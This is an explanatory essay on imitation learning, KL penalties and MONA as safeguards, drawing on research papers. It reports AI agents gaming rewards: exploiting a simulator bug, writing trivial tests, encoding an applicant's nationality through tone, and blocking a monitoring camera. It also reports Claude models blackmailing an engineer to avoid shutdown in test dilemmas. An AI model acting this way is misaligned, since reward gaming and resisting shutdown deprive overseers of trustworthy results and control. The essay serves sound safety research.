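An engineer who wants the best possible score will see a student's sticking to what its teacher does as a defect. It keeps the maze student off the shortcut and passes on the teacher's mistakes, as when the DeepMind agent followed an anti-expert. But someone worried about what a capable agent might do will see it as a safeguard, because people can foresee and check behaviour that people have demonstrated.

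Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend a strong form of the second view. They reply to six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, including one that the imitator might hide a goal of its own. Their claim does not rule out lesser harms or cover students that go on to learn by RL.

### A better technique and a bug

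The agent R2D3 departed from its human teachers in both welcome and unwelcome ways. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (Gulcehre, Paine et al., 2019) introduced eight tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, where the agent has to reach a large apple, usually behind a locked door. Three people recorded 100 demonstrations of each task. Colours and positions changed in every episode, so replaying a recording would not work.

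R2D3 learned six of the tasks and beat the average human score on four. Behaviour cloning learned none, and R2D3 without demonstrations never earned a positive reward.

In the Baseball task, the agent has to knock a ball off a high stand with a stick and use the ball to open a door. The human players' controls made it awkward to turn the stick. R2D3 followed the same plan more smoothly and outperformed them as a result.

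In Wall Sensor Stack, a door stays open only while a block touches a sensor on the wall. The demonstrators stacked two blocks so that one rested against the sensor. R2D3 discovered that pressing a block against the sensor in a precise way kept it active after contact had ended. This was a bug in the simulator, and no demonstrator had used it. When the researchers fixed the bug, the agent learned to stack the blocks. (The main text leaves this task out of the four where R2D3 beat people, while an appendix includes it in place of another. Only one of five runs learned it quickly, which may explain the difference.)

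In both tasks, the agent earned its reward for reaching the apple, so the reward doesn't show which departure the designers would welcome. The designers could tell the difference only because they knew how the sensor was supposed to work.

A weaker tie to the demonstrations seems to have made both departures possible. In four of the six tasks that R2D3 learned, including these two, it did best when only 1 in 256 of its training samples were demonstrations. With 32 samples in a batch, that is one demonstrated sequence in every eight batches. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that a larger share risks overfitting to the demonstrations.

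The maze has the same ambiguity. Suppose that one in ten walks along the shortcut includes a fall into a pit, which wastes five steps. The shortcut still earns 11.5 points more than the wall route on average. If each fall also does damage that the designers value at 50 points but the score omits, the real gain is 6.5 points. If they value the damage at 200 points, the shortcut is 8.5 points worse than the wall route. The student receives the same rewards in both cases, so it can't tell them apart by exploring further.

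*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) discusses a famous departure from human practice, Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. They could trust the result because winning is all that matters in Go. When the reward may be wrong, people may be unable to tell whether a baffling strategy is a discovery or an exploit.

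### Staying close to an imitation of people

A KL penalty for leaving the demonstrators' own policy rules out any action they never take. But engineers usually have only a model trained to imitate the demonstrators, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why the difference matters.

Suppose the demonstrators never press a certain button, but the imitator gives pressing it a probability of 1 in 1,000 because the demonstrations don't rule it out. The imitation is excellent by the usual measure, since the KL divergence from demonstrators to imitator is only 0.001. A student that always presses the button has a divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9, from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the demonstrators. A large enough reward can therefore outweigh the penalty for diverging from the imitator, even though no demonstrator would press the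 button.

More demonstrations may not remove such possibilities. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of its recordings and favours those with short descriptions. One explanation is that people will keep acting as before. Another is that they will do so until some new kind of event occurs, and then do whatever earns the most reward. Since the event has never happened, both explanations fit the recordings equally well, and the imitator can discount the second only because its description is longer.

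If that explanation takes 20 more bits to describe, its relative weight is about one in a million. A student can then switch to reward-seeking with a KL divergence of about 14 nats, the unit for divergences computed with natural logarithms. The switch adds this divergence roughly once, because the imitator soon assigns the new behaviour a high probability. Further recordings increase the divergence needed for the switch only extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

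Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent wrote a schoolteacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the pupil's. The agent earned more reward when a separate program rated the pupil's replies as more positive. The agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral over the conversation could not exceed 10 or 20 nats.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty replies. The pupil then sent empty replies too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget on the first few, after which Mixtral itself predicted more of them. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less reliably. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, chose Mixtral's own version of the schoolteacher over the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and over the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

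With a budget of 10 nats, the agent can always do something that Mixtral would do only once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers respond with repeated silence even that often, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than its budget suggests. The harm was slight, though, and the theory concerns an ideal imitator that nobody can build. The experiment also did not test the theory's assumption that the highest-scoring strategies are usually simple.

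Cohen and colleagues propose using a more cautious imitator as the reference. It takes each action with the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the demonstrators, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If one model gives left 0.9 and right 0.1, and another gives left 0.7 and right 0.3, the imitator goes left with probability 0.7, goes right with probability 0.1 and asks for help with probability 0.2. If one of the plausible models is correct, an action that the demonstrators never take gets a probability of zero. Requests for help become rare in theory, but nobody yet has a practical way to compute this imitator. They also accept that tying a system to a reference in this way could limit it if it is capable of outperforming people.

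### Approving steps instead of copying them

Farquhar and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, object that the distance in a KL penalty has no direct connection to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. Their method, MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), ties an agent to an overseer's judgement instead. In situation s, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

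r(s, a) + approval(s, a),

where r is the immediate reward and the approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. Ordinary RL also credits an action with the rewards that actually follow. MONA leaves these out, so training gives the agent no incentive to prepare a trick that pays off several steps later, unless the overseer approves of the preparation. In Wall Sensor Stack, for example, the agent reaches the apple some time after it tricks the sensor, so MONA would reward the trick only if the overseer thought it useful.

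The agent can still improve on its overseer. Suppose the approval is the reward the overseer would expect to earn by taking over after the action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as the overseer's own. In the maze, suppose the overseer usually walks along the wall but could find the way from the shortcut's first cell. That overseer would value a right turn at 22 points, so the agent would take it. An overseer who would turn back from that cell would value the same turn at 8 points, so the agent would keep to the wall. The overseer could also lower the approval to account for damage that the score omits.

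Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three settings:

- **Programming.** A Gemini model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, with reward for passing its own tests. Under ordinary RL, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. Under MONA, it earned less of the measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, thorough tests.
- **Loan decisions.** A model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided from its own summary. The researchers had arranged the data so that using nationality would raise the reward. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Under MONA, changing the nationality did not affect its performance, which was about the best possible without that information.
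- **A grid world with a camera.** The agent should push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the episode. With ordinary RL, it learned to block the camera and push in two boxes. With MONA, it pushed in one.

This protection usually reduces measured reward somewhat, and MONA would be unlikely to produce a Move 37, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend the method for the systems of 2025. MONA also doesn't prevent a trick that fits within a single step, such as writing a program that hard-codes the answers its tests expect.

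The approval also must not depend on the actual outcome. In one version of the loan task, a frozen model made the decision from the agent's summary, and the approval depended on how good that decision was. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined the grid world. In the original team's released data, an agent trained by ordinary RL cheated in 91.5% of episodes, while one trained with MONA never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%. Heath then replaced the exact approval scores with the predictions of a small trained classifier. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes.

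This result provides little evidence about safety, because an agent that usually fails has little chance to cheat. Heath's agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. The experiment does not show whether longer training with an imperfect overseer would bring back the intended behaviour, the cheating or both.

### Good conduct beyond the examples

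A student that copies good conduct perfectly in training may still behave badly elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI system declining similar temptations, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

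When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, so it could hide a problem by improving the score on the test that had exposed it.

In another dataset, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice that followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Training on only 3 million tokens of this data matched the result from 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the model did better in a broader assessment. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, misbehaviour on the original test was 19%.

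The model learned these reasons through supervised fine-tuning too, so the study is better evidence for using richer demonstrations than for leaving a student free to pursue reward. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward, and their audits cover a limited range of situations.

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, suggest why safe behavior may be especially hard to learn from examples. They trained students to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety, then measured how much each student's actions differed from its teacher's. One student flew a simulated quadcopter, and the other, a small language model, handled customer records while imitating GPT-5.2.

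| Student's task | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids danger zones | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Quadcopter | Withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Customer records | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Customer records | Follows safety rules | 16.5 | 25.9 |

Slutzky and colleagues argue that safe behaviour depends on the task in a more complicated way than behaviour that ignores safety. If a quadcopter's destination moves slightly, the direct route barely changes, but a route around a danger zone may have to switch to the other side of the zone. They prove a version of this for simple control systems, though their conditions don't always guarantee a difference.

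The results weaken the case for tying a student to its teacher as a safeguard, since the safe teacher's students copied it least accurately on new tasks. However, the errors measure how far the students departed from the teacher, not whether they had accidents, and a small departure near a danger zone can matter more than a large one in open air. The experiments also cover only imitation, so they don't show that a student trained by RL or with an overseer's approval would be safer.

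### What each side would need to show

Those who want students to depart freely from their teachers would need a way to recognise a harmful departure without relying on the reward that encouraged it. If students are instead kept close to their teachers, supporters of that constraint would need to show that it still works in situations missing from the demonstrations, and that preventing harm is worth losing the good strategies it rules out.

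Researchers could test both positions by building tasks with a mediocre teacher and two ways to beat it, a legitimate shortcut and a planted bug that earns the same reward. They would train identical clones of the teacher, each with unrestricted RL, a KL penalty or MONA. The overseer would know the task's purpose but not that the bug existed. They would then count how often each student used the shortcut, the bug or the teacher's route, both in the training tasks and in new ones.

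If the unrestricted students used the bug as readily as the shortcut, their higher scores would not justify letting them depart from the teacher. The safeguard would have prevented all the possible gains if the restricted students used neither. The best result for either kind of training would be a student that regularly used the shortcut but not the bug, including in new tasks.
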